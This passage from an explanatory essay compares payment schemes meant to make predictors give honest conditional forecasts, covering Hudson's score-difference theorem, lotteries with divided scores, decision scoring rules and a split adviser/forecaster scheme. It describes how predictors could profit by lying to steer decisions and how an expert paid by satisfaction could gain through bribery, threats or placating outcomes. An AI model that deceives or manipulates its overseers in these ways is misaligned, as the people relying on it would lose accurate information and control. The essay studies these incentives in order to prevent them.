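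Outside equilibrium, the doubling can reward a predictor for lying. If action A succeeds with probability 0.5, the rival reports 0.9 for it, and the decision maker takes it, then an honest predictor's expected payment under the Brier score is 0.32. A predictor that reports 0.39 triggers the doubling and raises its expected payment to 0.59. The other two versions exclude this payment because they require honesty about the action taken to be strictly best whatever the rival reports.

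Even the stricter condition doesn't seem to be enough. Suppose the decision maker doubles a predictor's payment whenever its rival's forecast for the action taken is below 0.2 or above 0.8. A predictor can't change its rival's forecast, so honesty is still strictly best for any action taken, and an honest predictor still never expects to lose. So neither predictor expects a negative payment in equilibrium. That is possible only if both have the same loss from misreporting, so both expect zero, and the two steps of the proof still work. This payment appears to meet every condition in the 2025 version, but it doesn't have the required form because the rival's forecast changes how much a predictor's own accuracy is worth.

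Payments like this one don't always add up to zero. If the predictors report 0.5 and 0.1 for A and the decision maker takes A, the accurate predictor expects to gain 0.64 and the other to lose 0.32. The decision maker pays the difference of 0.32. Two predictors who split their earnings could therefore profit by arranging to disagree.

### A version of the theorem that holds

Neither these counterexamples nor the following repair comes from Hudson's papers. The repair adds the requirement that the payments sum to zero whatever the predictors report. It applies to two predictors, two outcomes and a smooth payment that depends only on the forecasts for the action taken.

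Let p be a predictor's forecast, let r be its rival's, and let x be 1 after a success and 0 after a failure. Honesty must be best for every true chance, so the slope of the payment in p must have the form w(p, r)(x − p), where w is never negative. The rival's payment is the negative of this one, so the slope in r is −w(r, p)(x − r). Differentiating the first slope in r must give the same result as differentiating the second in p:

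W(p, r)(x − p) = −W(r, p)(x − r),

where W is the derivative of w in its second argument. The equation has to hold for x = 0 and for x = 1. Subtracting one case from the other gives W(p, r) = −W(r, p), and putting this back into the case x = 0 gives (r − p)W(p, r) = 0. So W is zero whenever the forecasts differ, which means that the rival's forecast can't affect how strongly the payment rewards a predictor's own accuracy. What remains is a proper score for p minus the same score for r.

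Hudson concludes from his theorem that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are very unlikely to arise by accident, and that someone therefore has to build them in. The counterexamples don't undermine this conclusion, since they also reward each predictor for beating a rival.

The theorem covers only symmetric payments and a decision maker that always takes the best action, so its result need not hold for schemes that drop either condition. Other researchers have proposed such schemes, most of which need only one forecaster.

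### Taking every action some of the time

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, keep the payment symmetric and have the decision maker choose by lottery. Every action has some chance of being taken, and the decision maker divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action it took. If d(a) is the chance of action a and s(a) is the expected score on it, the forecaster's expected payment is the sum over all actions of

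d(a) × s(a)/d(a) = s(a).

The chances cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the decision maker took every action and scored every forecast. It therefore can't gain by changing the lottery.

The table applies this to the usual example, in which A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. It uses the logarithmic score to compare an honest forecaster with one that reports 0.2 for A. In the lotteries, the decision maker takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other action with probability 0.1.

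| Choice and payment | Honest | Reports 0.2 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better-looking action, ordinary score | −0.693 | −0.562 |
| Lottery, ordinary score | −0.680 | −0.598 |
| Lottery, score divided by the action's chance | −1.255 | −1.479 |
| The same, but the decision maker ignores four in five draws of the worse-looking action | −0.867 | −0.796 |

With a lottery alone, a predictor still gains by lying. With the division, it loses 0.223, which is exactly the loss from misreporting A. In the last row, the decision maker announces a lottery but mostly refuses to carry out its worse results. The real chances are then 98% and 2%, so the division uses the wrong numbers and the predictor gains by lying again. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking bad actions at random and may not know the exact chances.

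Chen and colleagues designed the scheme for markets, where each trader earns the improvement on the previous forecast. In their example, a project manager chooses between two developers, and the market puts their chances of finishing on time at 60% and 80%. A trader believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the manager always hires the developer who looks better, the trader can steer the decision, like the last trader in Hanson's market. By pushing the forecast for the stronger developer below 70%, the trader gets the weaker one hired and earns 0.02 under the Brier score, whereas honest forecasts would earn nothing.

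With the lottery and the division, the trader expects to earn 0.02 from its honest correction however likely the manager is to hire each developer. Pushing the forecast for the stronger developer down to 69% would cost the trader 0.024. A trader who can trade more than once may still bluff early and profit from other people's mistakes later, as in ordinary prediction markets.

The division also produces very large payments. Suppose the market starts at 0.5 for every action and uses the Brier score. A perfect forecast improves the score by 0.5, so the market's patron may have to pay 5 if the action taken had a 10% chance, and 500 if it had a 0.1% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the patron's possible loss has no limit if the chance of some action can get arbitrarily close to zero.

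One proposal is for the decision maker to set a budget and take the best-looking action as often as the budget allows. To stay within a budget of 5 whatever the forecasts are, it must give every action at least a 10% chance of being chosen. With two actions, it can still take the better-looking one 90% of the time. With ten, it must choose among them with equal probability, so it gains nothing from the forecasts.

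No payment scheme can strictly reward honesty about every action in such a market without the full lottery. Suppose an action has no chance of being taken, and two traders agree about everything except that action. Any given report has the same expected payment for both traders, so the scheme can't make each trader's honest report that trader's only best one. Chen and colleagues give essentially this proof. Hudson's disagreement-seeking rule doesn't need a lottery because correcting a false forecast changes the choice.

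Despite its drawbacks, the full lottery gets honest forecasts for every action from a single predictor, and it doesn't require shared knowledge. A decision maker who can tolerate trying every action, such as a website choosing between page layouts, has little need for a second predictor.

### Paying an expert by results

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give up symmetry instead. One expert recommends an action, the decision maker takes it, and the expert's payment depends on the resulting utility, a number for how much the decision maker values the outcome. Because a success pays more than a failure, the expert no longer prefers a predictable failure.

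The simplest version gives the expert a share of the results. If a success is worth 1 to the decision maker and the expert receives a tenth of it, the expert expects 0.05 from recommending A and 0.025 from recommending B, so it recommends A. But the expert has no reason to reveal how likely A is to succeed.

To learn the recommended action's expected utility, the decision maker can sell the expert shares at a rising price. Suppose the expert reports that the action has expected utility m. It receives m shares, each paying the utility obtained, for a total price of m²/2. If the action's true expected utility is u, the expert expects to gain mu − m²/2, which is highest when m = u. For example, if A has expected utility 0.5 and B has 0.25, an expert who recommends A and reports 0.5 expects to gain 0.125. Reporting 0.6 for A lowers this to 0.12, and recommending B with an honest report lowers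 it to 0.031. The expert therefore recommends the best action and reveals its value.

When the only outcomes are success and failure, four times the payment equals the Brier score plus a bonus of 2 for a success. The bonus makes up for the low score that honest forecasters earn when the chance of success is near 0.5, so their expected payment always rises with the true chance.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when there are more than two outcomes, the expert's payment can't strictly reward an honest forecast of anything about the outcome beyond expected utility. Suppose a hospital values a full recovery at 1, a partial recovery at 0.5 and death at 0. One treatment always brings a partial recovery. Another brings a full recovery 55% of the time and death otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.55. An expert paid in shares will recommend the second treatment and report 0.55, but it gains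 nothing by reporting the 45% chance of death.

The hospital might add a small accuracy payment, say 0.2 times the Brier score, to get the whole distribution. An honest expert then earns 0.5 for the certain treatment, since its outcome is perfectly predictable, and 0.55 − 0.099 = 0.451 for the better treatment, so the expert recommends the worse one. If the hospital cuts the accuracy payment to 0.05 times the score, the expert recommends the better treatment here, but would still recommend the worse one if the better treatment's chance of full recovery were 51%. With any positive weight on accuracy, the expert will recommend the worse treatment in some pairs that are close enough in value.

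Two predictors paid the score difference would both have to report the 45% chance of death.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also allow for a decision maker that learns something privately before acting, which caused serious trouble for conditional forecasts. For each thing the decision maker might learn, the expert gives a separate recommendation and holds shares that pay only in that case. In the hospital where only the doctors can see which patients are frail, an expert could recommend extra care for both frail and robust patients, and would profit from it.

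Their results carry over to several experts with a few changes. One consequence is that the decision maker shouldn't let experts sell shares short, because short sellers would profit if the project went badly.

### Splitting the task between two predictors

In a comment on Hudson and Treutlein's 2023 post, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler use for a second predictor. The decision maker asks one predictor, the adviser, which action to take. It then asks the other, the forecaster, what will happen if it takes that action. The decision maker follows the advice, pays the adviser in proportion to the utility obtained, and pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score.

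In the hospital example, the adviser recommends the treatment worth 0.55, because its payment rises with utility. The forecaster reports a 55% chance of full recovery and a 45% chance of death. It cannot influence the choice of treatment, because the hospital has already made it. The hospital gets the best action and an honest distribution for it, as it would under the score difference.

The scheme also keeps both predictors honest when their beliefs differ. In the earlier case, the true chances were 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, but one predictor believed they were 0.5 and 0.55. Paying by score difference led the better-informed predictor to lie about A. If that predictor is the adviser under this scheme, it recommends A. The mistaken forecaster then reports 0.5 for A, which is slightly wrong but does not harm the choice.

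If the roles are reversed, both predictors are still honest, but the mistaken adviser recommends B. The forecaster correctly reports a 10% chance of success, but a decision maker that follows the scheme still takes B. If it instead rejected recommendations with poor forecasts, the forecaster could influence the choice again. So honesty doesn't guarantee a good decision, and the decision maker has to give the advisory role to whichever predictor knows more.

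Oesterheld suggested letting the forecaster see an estimate from the adviser, so the final forecast could draw on what both know. Letting the adviser see the forecasts first is riskier, because the forecaster could then get the adviser to recommend something more predictable by understating A's chances.

He also mentioned auctioning the right to decide. The winner pays its bid, or the second-highest bid, and receives the utility from its decision. With the beliefs above and a second-price auction, the better-informed predictor bids 0.6 and the mistaken one bids 0.55, so the first wins and chooses A. If the mistaken predictor believed that B had a 0.65 chance, it would win, choose B and lose 0.5 on average. Like the optimistic rule, the auction acts on the most optimistic forecast and makes the predictor that gave it bear the loss if it is wrong.

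### What the score difference offers in exchange

Oesterheld asked whether the zero-sum scheme had any concrete advantage, since the divided scheme gives the same information and tolerates different beliefs. Hudson replied that the zero-sum scheme doesn't require anyone to specify the decision maker's utility function. He argued that if people could write down what they value, they could train an AI system to maximise it directly, without the predictors.

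Oesterheld wasn't convinced, because paying by results doesn't require a utility function in advance either. The decision maker can ask one expert for full forecasts, choose the action it likes best, and then judge how good the one actual outcome was. With the score difference, the decision maker never has to make that judgement, but it does have to compare whole distributions before acting, which Oesterheld thought was much harder than judging a single outcome. A forecast covering just twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient has to assign probabilities to more than a million combinations.

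Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the full distribution than to let a stated utility function effectively determine the choice. Oesterheld answered that a person could do this under either scheme, so the point didn't favour the score difference. He also worried that predictors would look for actions whose forecasts appeal to people, including people who reason badly about risk. That incentive should be weak under the score difference, at least with shared knowledge, but the decision maker can still misread an honest forecast.

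Hudson later conceded that even ten or so outcomes are hard for a person to weigh. He suggested a debate in which one system groups the outcomes into a few clusters and another may split a cluster further. Ideally, the first system would propose the fewest clusters for which no further split would change the decision. Because the forecast fixes the facts, the debaters could mislead only by choosing which facts to show. He has not published a test of the idea.

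Hudson's papers give a better argument against paying by results. If payment depends on how satisfied the decision maker says it is, an expert gains from actions that change what the decision maker says. Hudson notes that an outcome may alter the decision maker's values or its ability to report them, and in the longer account he mentions bribery and threats. For example, if a hospital pays an adviser according to patients' ratings, the adviser does best to recommend a drug that makes patients content without curing them.

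Two predictors paid the score difference have no such reason to favour the drug. But if they forecast only ratings, the drug still has the best honest forecast and the hospital picks it. To avoid this, the hospital has to ask them to forecast cures as well, and give cures enough weight.

After talking with Treutlein, Oesterheld noted that the score difference has one clear advantage over his divided scheme. It works for almost any ranking of distributions, while his scheme assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a payment can get a single expert to recommend the decision maker's favourite action if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences, in a weak sense that the paper defines.

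A hospital that refuses any treatment with more than a 1% risk of paralysis, but is indifferent to risks below that, can't design a payment that makes a single expert recommend treatments by that rule. The expert's best expected payment is a convex function of the true distribution. If it is the same at risks of 0.5% and 1%, with everything else changing in proportion, it can't be lower at 1.5%. The expert would therefore be at least as willing to recommend the treatment with a 1.5% risk, which the hospital would refuse, as the one with a 1% risk. When two experts are each paid the difference between their scores, the hospital applies the cut-off itself to the forecasts it receives.

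Oesterheld noted that strictly convex preferences are even easier to accommodate, because one predictor is enough. If it is paid with a proper score whose expected value under honest reporting equals the decision maker's own valuation of the distribution, it will recommend the best action and report the whole distribution honestly. He didn't think the wider range of preferences was very important, because he finds expected utility far more plausible than the alternatives. But hospitals and regulators do use cut-offs like the one for paralysis, and a decision maker who wants to keep one can't delegate the choice to an expert paid by results.
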